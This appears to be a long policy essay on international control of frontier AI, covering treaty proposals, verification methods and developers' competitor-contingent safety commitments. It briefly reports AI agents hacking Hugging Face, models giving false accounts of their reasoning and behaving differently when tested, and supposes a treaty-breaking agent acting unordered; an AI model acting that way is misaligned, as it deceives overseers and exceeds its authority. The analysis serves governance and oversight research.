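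In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas had earlier proposed starting with a less demanding framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and institutions and then negotiate detailed duties in separate protocols. States protected the ozone layer this way. They adopted a convention in 1985 that required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, then agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Villalobos and Maas favoured a hybrid that would include some specific duties from the start, on matters where states already agree.

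A sceptical government could join such a convention, and so enter the negotiations, without accepting a halt. But it could also refuse every later protocol, and under Article 34 those protocols would not bind it, just as they would not bind a state outside the convention. This process can be slow. The first binding targets under the 1992 climate convention, set in the Kyoto Protocol, did not apply until 2008, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

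### What governments have supported so far

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that a 21st country had joined by the next day. The original 20 countries have about 6 per cent of the world's population.

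Seven weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as signing on the opening day. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that on 23 November Macron gave the totals as 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain market access. That proposal resembles the outcasting that Hathaway and Shapiro describe.

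Signatories of the Paris Call commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Developers that signed also promise to disclose known risks, to maintain ways to shut down models they control, and to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

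On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to finish it within a year, with independent oversight. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and help for countries that lack the means to apply them. The Secretary-General cannot oblige any state to negotiate the framework, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

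In early December several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to a still newer document, the ten Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A British charity, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the companies to Scotland. They may influence what a domestic court considers reasonable care, but they cannot count towards a practice among states.

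### Whether any of this is salient

Under Dworkin's principle of salience, other states can acquire a duty to join once a significant number of states with a significant population have agreed on a practice. The nine states on the Dutch list have about 4 per cent of the world's people. Macron's later total is higher, but still a small minority of governments. The UN framework might attract nearly every state, but so far there is only a request to discuss it.

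The number of signatories may grow, so the content of these agreements matters more. None of them limits training. If a hundred states signed the Paris Call, the remaining states might acquire a pro tanto duty to help with evaluations and warn others about serious incidents, but they would have no duty to stop anyone training a model with 10^24 operations, because nobody would have agreed to that. Incident reporting is closest to an emerging practice, since the September call, the Paris Call and Guterres all ask for it, but the Paris text only recognises the value of strengthening existing arrangements.

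Dworkin's principle also uses the wrong measure, because it counts states and people, while the success of a limit on frontier AI depends on binding those who can build it. A treaty between the United States and China would restrain most of the leading developers, but two states are hardly a significant number. If 150 states without a frontier developer signed a treaty with the same terms, they would easily pass the numerical tests but restrain almost nobody. The principle might then oblige the United States and China to join a treaty they had no part in writing. Similarly, about half the world's states have signed or joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that has the weapons has done so.

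### The draft before the imagined court

A judge on Dworkin's imagined court who wanted to enforce the draft today would have to choose a limit on training. Moral principles would not give her a reason to choose 10^24 operations over 10^23 or 10^26. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and they chose a low figure as a precaution. Dworkin left such choices to a legislature, so his court could not order rich states to double their aid. For the same reason, it could not impose the draft's limits before states had agreed on them.

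Suppose they had, and all 33 of Finke's signatories had joined. Those states have just under 30 per cent of the world's people and include four of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The imagined court might well find this significant and hold Brazil to the limits. But if it treated the limits as legislation, which they resemble, Dworkin would require four majorities, and the 33 states fall far short of half the General Assembly and half the world's population. He never explained which test applies to a treaty like this.

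The duty to mitigate fits better, because difficulty in coordinating was one of the defects Dworkin wanted states to reduce. Scher and colleagues describe developers and governments as stuck in such a coordination problem. If uncontrolled AI could kill people in every country, a government that did nothing to improve coordination would neglect its own citizens as well as foreigners.

How hard it is to get governments to cooperate depends on what they believe about superintelligence. A government that expects it to destroy whoever builds it sees nothing to gain by winning the race. That government is in something like an assurance game, where it would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same, and inspections could give it that trust. A government that thinks the danger is small and the advantage enormous is in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections would do less to change its behavior.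 It would need either evidence that the danger is greater than it thinks or a penalty large enough to outweigh the advantage.

Parts of the draft would also count against it on Dworkin's theory. One of his aims for international law was to give people everywhere some part in their own governance, but the draft would let two governments decide how many chips a university in Barbados may own. Mia Mottley, the country's prime minister, complained at the November summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Another aim was to protect states from attack, which is hard to reconcile with a power to sabotage outsiders. The treaty would have a better claim to bind outsiders if its council were broader and it allowed disruption only with the Security Council's authorization, though it would then be slower to act.

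### Obeying the limits and negotiating them

A government persuaded by the draft might wonder whether it should obey the limits immediately. For the United States, this would mean stopping all frontier training. By the draft's estimate, stopping would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up; Finke puts the present gap at around seven months. A short delay might be worth something if researchers used it well, but it is not what the draft was designed to achieve. An enforced rule that everyone must stop gives little reason to think that one state should stop alone.

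A better argument for stopping alone is that nobody may gamble with other people's lives, whatever competitors do. This argument applies only if training the next model is such a gamble, so it depends on the danger of the particular model, not on the draft's figure of 10^24 operations. It would require a developer to stop when its models become too dangerous to build, which could happen far above that figure or, with better algorithms, below it.

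A duty to negotiate is much less demanding. A state can attend talks, offer its own text and report serious incidents while its companies continue training. The legal basis is still weak, because the duty to cooperate that the International Court of Justice recognised in 2025 rests largely on environmental instruments. The moral basis is stronger. Hobbes, Kant and Rawls all thought that people without effective common institutions must help to create them. The first steps here are also easy to take, because the draft's staged plan starts with transparency and confidence-building, before anyone has to stop training.

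A government could fail in this duty by stalling, even if it sent a delegation to every meeting. Delay matters because chips spread to more places every year, and Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the harder an agreement will be to monitor.

The United States has come close to refusing to negotiate. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China called for shared global governance that week, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports. Neither country signed the Paris Call, though the American Treasury Secretary took part in the Paris discussions. A state may reasonably want different terms, so rejecting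 the November 2025 draft breaches no duty to negotiate, but it is much harder to defend rejecting every possible international control in advance.

### If the limits are a mistake

Trump also said that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown. If those who want to press ahead are right, the last condition of the principle of salience is not met, because wider adoption of the draft would make the international order worse. States would then have no duty to join it, however many others had signed.

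Advanced AI may speed up the search for cures, so a halt of several decades could let millions of people die of diseases it would have helped treat. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo benefits, risk leaking sensitive information and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. It would put AI infrastructure under central control and have governments monitor researchers. They reply that the current race is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because a handful of people could control the first superintelligence. This reply will not reassure anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close or that it would give its owners so much power.

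Expert opinion does not settle the matter. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Most respondents gave a lower figure, but even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. An opponent who thinks 10 per cent is too high therefore still has to argue that the risk is far lower, that a halt would do little to reduce it, or that enforcing one would create comparable dangers, such as a war over a bombed data centre. The last two arguments may persuade cautious governments as well as enthusiasts, since the draft allows that a secret programme might still succeed.

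On Dworkin's principle, a government's duty depends on whether wider adoption of a treaty would in fact improve legitimacy, not on whether the government believes it would. A government that wrongly dismissed the danger would therefore have a duty that it denied having. Dworkin's imagined court could correct it, but in reality nobody has the authority to do so. Besson holds that a democratic state's consent matters when people reasonably disagree, which seems to favour letting such a government stay out. She makes an exception where basic equality and dignity are at stake. Human survival surely qualifies, but the dispute is about whether survival is at stake.

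Opponents of a halt can still accept narrower rules. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the Security Council that states start with agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Finke's fixed period could also make a broader limit easier to accept, because doubters would give up much less under a five-year limit than under a halt of several decades. Scher and colleagues think even five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they fear it would not be long enough.

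## How verification changes what states can owe each other

Even under a five-year limit on frontier AI, each government would wonder whether the others were complying. Dworkin did not face this problem because he gave his imagined court effective sanctions and assumed it could establish the facts. Without such a court, states need ways to find out what happened, decide whether it broke the rules, and penalise whoever was responsible. They can have one of these without the others, and what they can fairly demand of each other depends on which they have.

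### Detection, judgment and penalty

In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found evidence that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. In April 1993 the agency's board decided that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement and reported the breach to the UN Security Council. The Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear weapon. The inspectors had detected the violation, but the sanctions came too late to stop North Korea from building a weapon.

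The IAEA verifies compliance and leaves enforcement to states, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. This division of labour was deliberate. American officials made a similar division before the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Their 1989 assessment, cited in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), separated collecting information from judging whether cheating would matter strategically, and from having countermeasures ready in time.

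Neither side in START had a court to turn to. Each monitored the other, judged for itself whether the other was complying, and could rebuild its own forces if the other cheated. In an assurance game, where a state wants to hold back if its rival does, good monitoring may be enough by itself, because it can give the state confidence that its rival is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state must also face a penalty for cheating, but the penalty can simply be that the other side stops holding back. States can therefore owe each other restraint without anything like Dworkin's court. The drawback is that each party judges its own case, a problem Kant saw in a world without judges.

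### What inspectors would check

Baker and colleagues based their study on existing research and interviews with 18 experts. They imagine that governments and companies confidentially declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then have four things to check:

- whether the declared work happened as described;
- whether that work obeyed the rules;
- whether the declared chips also did something undeclared;
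- whether anyone has large groups of chips that they did not declare.

A cheat will go for the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as likely to catch one as that check is.

Counting chips is the simplest method of verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The drawback of inspections is that they let foreigners into buildings that hold some of a country's most valuable secrets.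 Chips that reported their own location would make some visits unnecessary, but Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that secure versions were at least two years away.

An inspector who has counted the chips still does not know which programs they run. Security features inside a chip could keep a signed record of those programs. They could also let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a rival would most like to steal. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential tests of this kind with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually give inspectors a fuller view than any other, but they doubt that today's chips would withstand attacks by a determined government. A state may also distrust chips that its rival designed.

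Inspectors could instead attach their own devices. Some would record the data passing between chips. Others would measure things such as power use, so that inspectors could estimate how much work the chips had done. Inspectors would then rerun a sample of the declared work in a small data centre that both sides guard. These devices could work with chips already in use, but a thorough system might need millions of them, parts of it have not been invented yet, and the estimates would have a margin of error. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to get raw evidence of what a cluster of chips is doing, though inspectors would still have to work out whether the activity was allowed.

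Methods that rely on people are ready now. Employees can report violations, inspectors can interview staff, and intelligence agencies can gather information as they already do. All three can uncover any kind of violation, including one at a site inspectors don't know about. They take advantage of the number of people involved in frontier projects. Google, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. It is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Fewer people will know as AI takes over more of the research. These methods reveal few trade secrets if the questions stay narrow. Intelligence gathering doesn't need the target state's permission, but other governments may have no way to check what an agency says it found.

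The draft treaty's ban on some kinds of AI research would be harder to verify than its limit on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for watching known AI organisations and five for checking the use of declared chips. The other three are more prevention than verification, since they would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

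Many verification methods have precedents. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI companies could host auditors in the same way. A less familiar proposal is to have an AI system read a company's code and report only whether it contains banned research. This would protect trade secrets, but outsiders would need to know that the review took place every time and that the reviewing system was reliable. Scher expects automated checks to work best on declared organisations, and whistleblowers and intelligence to work best on hidden ones. He rates whistleblowing and interviews as straightforward to set up, while methods for checking chip use still need a lot of research.

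These measures would be the most intrusive. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, international search warrants and sting operations, and he warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. States have sometimes accepted intrusive powers in treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever made such a demand.

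Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They think that if dangerous systems came to need less computing power, finding hidden chips would become infeasible first, while inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent violations indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time for building defences. A duty of restraint that depends on verification may therefore lapse as the technology improves, even if every state has kept its word.

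Verification also affects which rules a treaty can contain. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up one type of missile but could keep another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. Nobody has an instrument that measures how dangerous an AI model is. MIRI, the institute behind the November 2025 draft, says in its *Summary* (2026) that evaluating the capabilities of frontier systems is still difficult. The imagined court could perhaps enforce a rule against building dangerous systems. A real treaty is more likely to limit computing, because inspectors can measure that, even though such a limit will prohibit some harmless models and may miss some dangerous ones.

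### How likely detection has to be

In the missile example, restraint was better whatever the rival did once proceeding carried a guaranteed penalty above 2. Suppose instead that the penalty is 10, but a state that proceeds suffers it only if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *q*. The expected penalty is then 10*q*, so restraint is better whatever the rival does once *q* exceeds one in five. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a state whose rival proceeds gets 2 − 10*q* by proceeding and 0 by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 5 − 10*q* by proceeding and 4 by holding back, so restraint is better once *q* exceeds one in ten.

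Imperfect monitoring can therefore support a duty to comply. If six independent methods each had a 4 per cent chance of catching a cheat, together they would have about a 22 per cent chance (1 − 0.96^6). Baker and colleagues describe their six kinds of verification as largely independent, but the calculation holds only if all six apply to the violation a cheat would choose.

It also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state and that other states always punish a guilty one. Suppose inspectors accuse a compliant state with probability *f*, and other states impose the penalty *P* on an accused state with probability *r*. Restraint is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, only if *rP*(*q* − *f*) is greater than 2.

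| Penalty | Chance that others punish | Chance of a false alarm | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 30% |

False alarms also make the agreement worth less to states that keep it. With a penalty of 10 and a false alarm one time in five, two honest states would each expect 2 instead of 4. They would each get 2 by racing, so they would have no reason to sign. In practice, false alarms can do far more harm. In 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that UN inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. Baker and colleagues suggest that states respond to ambiguous evidence in stages, first asking for an explanation and investigating more closely, and only later considering temporarily shutting down suspect chips or imposing partial penalties.

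Unwillingness to punish is probably the more common failure. Sanctions hurt the states that impose them, allies protect one another, and permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that enforcement remains difficult in times of geopolitical tension even where bodies such as the IAEA can verify compliance. With a penalty of 10, even perfect detection would not be enough to deter violations if others punished them less than one time in five. Some violations might also make punishment impossible, for example if a secret project gave one state a decisive advantage.

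A penalty of 10 is also large for a game in which successful cooperation is worth only 4. Gan's is smaller, because a state that catches its rival cheating simply resumes its own programme. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating no better than pausing, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Even so, a government that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. That may be tolerable for fishing quotas, but when a technology might kill everyone, other states could reasonably want a much higher chance of detection, in case a government is desperate or misjudges its chances.

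Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so the time a cheat needs to catch up with the leader, whose development is paused, falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. Inspectors then have to find violations faster, which costs more. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but they show how a state could lose its reason to comply even if the rules and its rivals stay the same.

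States are the main difficulty, because a government running its own secret project doesn't have to fear the police. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because companies and individuals usually obey the law.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building part of a treaty's enforcement into the AI systems that governments use. A state would set up its AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would violate the treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for relevant provisions, consider how to interpret them, and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse. For example, if the treaty limited the size of training runs, an official who wanted to plan a larger one would have to do it without such agents.

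This would prevent some breaches that inspectors could otherwise discover only afterwards, and other states might then accept fewer inspections. It would also deal with a problem that AI agents create. An agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without orders because it judged that the government would benefit. Other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and would probably assume that the government had.

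The technical obstacles are serious. In a 2025 international law competition for students, judges who did not know that AI had written some of the entries gave those entries average to superior marks, but found their legal analysis weak. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so weak analysis may be the easiest problem to solve. A more worrying problem is that a model's account of its reasoning can be false. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct way to identify customary law, but had not used it to reach their own answers. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

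Even if an agent follows the law perfectly, other states still need to check whether its government really uses that agent and will keep using it. The agents might also interpret unclear provisions in favor of the states that deployed them. *Treaty-Following AI* considers special rules of interpretation and an arbitral body to settle such questions, which would bring back an outside judge. Treaty-following agents could reduce how much states need to inspect, but they cannot replace inspection, and they would do nothing about states that never signed the treaty.

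### Preparing before there is a treaty

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how this will work. Two months earlier the two countries had set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported. Such talks are a start, but a state that distrusts its rival has little reason to change its plans because of a promise that nobody can check.

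Most of the technical verification methods will take years to develop. Scher and Thiergart list several that need an early start, including data centres that both sides trust, systems for tracking chips, and protection of models against theft. If governments wait until an accident convinces them they need a treaty, they may have only inspections, informants and spies to rely on.

This is the basis for a present duty to prepare. Like other forms of the duty to help build, it is easier to defend than a duty to stop, because it does not leave a state exposed. A state can pay for research on monitoring devices and find out whether its rivals are serious while its developers keep working. That burden seems light enough to satisfy Rawls.

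Preparation also depends less on other states' cooperation. Valentini excuses people from doing their share when it would achieve nothing, but that excuse is harder to use here because a device tested in one country this year can serve a treaty among several countries later. Scher and Thiergart also note that many of the same methods could help enforce domestic law in the meantime. Some of the work needs a partner, since neither side will trust equipment that only the other has examined, but a government that cannot find one can still offer to collaborate. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries might do such research together.

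Governments often say they would accept limits if they could trust their rivals to comply. A government that says this but will not help develop ways to verify compliance has a weak excuse for continuing without limits, and Hobbes would have doubted that it sincerely wanted peace.

Developers have a similar duty, and in some ways are better placed to carry it out, since they run the data centres and employ the people who would notice a violation. They could let outsiders test monitoring equipment in part of a data centre, protect employees who report violations, and keep records that are hard to alter. Dong notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can prove facts to an outsider without revealing a model's weights or data. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo asks companies and governments which claims they most need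 to verify. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in the answer, but answering would take a developer almost no effort.

A state's duty to develop ways for others to check on it is mainly moral. A lawyer could try to derive it from the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, but no court has yet recognized it as a legal duty.

The duty to develop and test verification equipment also has limits. It is not a duty to install the equipment everywhere, because a system that lets foreign inspectors see how people use AI could also let a government watch its own citizens. Sharing the location of every data centre before a rival does the same might help the rival more than it helps peace. The United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were, but as part of agreements that bound both. Governments can also use preparation to put off a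 decision. A government could fund studies for ten years without letting an inspector into a single building, so its efforts should be judged by completed trials and not by money spent. And if a particular model is too dangerous to build, paying for sensors does not give a developer the right to build it.

Baker and colleagues offer a reason to prepare for a treaty even to people who oppose it and think the dangers of AI are exaggerated. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If sellers could show how buyers were using the chips, the government could allow more sales without giving up its security aims.

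## Safety standards that developers recommend for all but do not promise alone

A developer can adopt safety rules without waiting for a treaty or the equipment to verify one. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic defined capability levels, matched them with safeguards, and committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

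Under that promise, Anthropic was supposed to stop, with one exception set out in a footnote. It reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

### The change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the plans the company expects to achieve whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will promote the recommendations through example, research and lobbying, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that the company saw little point in binding itself alone while rivals were "blazing ahead".

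The two lists differ most clearly for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log and analyse its critical development work, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports for outsiders to review. It recommends that every frontier developer go further and argue convincingly that:

- even attackers backed by major states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe;
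- no insider could do so either, including the chief executive;
- the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Anthropic mostly promises to do certain work, but it recommends that all developers achieve a certain result. It could do all the work it promises and still not have a safe model.

The recommendations are an ideal standard. Anthropic thinks they would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged whether each one's case for safety was good enough. Under one recommendation, developers should protect their models against the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide regime, but developers inside the regime need not treat one another as threats. A developer acting alone would therefore need stronger security than one in an enforced regime, because it would also have to guard against other developers.

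### Three promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic also made three competitor-contingent commitments, which apply only if its competitors' position or conduct meets a stated condition. Their latest wording is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic still listed that version as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Situation | Condition | Promise |
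|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
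| A competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic has strong evidence of a significantly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. It had this situation in mind when it changed the policy, and this is also when outsiders would most want a promise.

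Both promises to delay also apply only if Anthropic has good evidence of how advanced and how careful its rivals are, and rivals keep most of that evidence secret. Anthropic could instead have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a careless rival was about to overtake it.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may also pause in cases the commitments do not cover, and in the July version it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. These additions clarify that the policy allows such pauses, but they do not oblige Anthropic to make one.

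### Applying them in November 2026

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic might "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with the trend likely to accelerate further. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, a year at double the rate is equivalent to multiplying it by 81.

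On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had written a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, and it was still "evaluating the implications".

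Anthropic's promise for when it leads probably does not apply. Whether the company is about to have a highly capable model is arguable, since it announced an expected rate of progress and did not identify a model. But the promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI was starting to build better AI "across the industry", so he can hardly claim such evidence.

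The promise to match careful competitors does not seem to apply either. OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face alarmed Amodei, who wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic probably does not now have strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold could contain catastrophic risk. The promise to copy a better safeguard could apply at any time, but it does not require delay.

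The announcement therefore probably did not trigger any promise to delay. It may have a procedural effect, because Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model.

Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development plans that result. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve. This is a real check, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also takes the company to be claiming in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it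 succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Managers who believe this have a strong interest in finding that the conditions for delay do not hold.

Outsiders can check some of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and can disagree with Anthropic in public, though it cannot make Anthropic delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster.

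### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's default is thus to keep its safeguards, and it may relax them only if it has evidence about a rival. Anthropic, by contrast, needs evidence about its rivals before its promises to delay apply. OpenAI's wording is therefore stricter when nobody knows what rivals are doing, though OpenAI still decides whether the risks have changed.

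Google DeepMind committed to less in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted similar ones. It also warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same. It did not say how many others would have to act, or what it would do if only some did.

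### Whether stopping alone makes things worse

Anthropic defended the February change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to improve its safety while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said the result could be "a world that is less safe". It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

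This argument is about safety rather than profit. A developer cannot justify endangering other people because it would otherwise lose customers, but it might be able to justify continuing if stopping would leave those people in more danger.

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026) adds that safety work takes time and money, so a developer needs a lead over its rivals to do it. Decker argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he insists that this did not influence his views. His argument gives a leader a reason to keep some of its lead, but not to extend it as far as possible. A lead also doesn't help safety if the company never uses it to slow down.

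In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a long dispute by attacking what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander restates his preferences. He would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. Failing that, he would like the most safety-minded companies to agree on one among themselves. If neither happens, he wants to keep open the option of the careful companies building advanced AI first and using their lead to make it safe.

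Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this last option amounts to the nationalist argument for racing. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good side build something dangerous as fast as they can. Every developer can call itself the good side, so the public cannot use that claim to decide which developer should go first. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than it may seem, since both want a global pause.

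Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle course between stopping for good and carrying on at full speed, which people in this dispute often assume are a developer's only options. A company would stop work on new capabilities, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume if its pause did not lead others to pause. President Kennedy made a similar offer on atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963.

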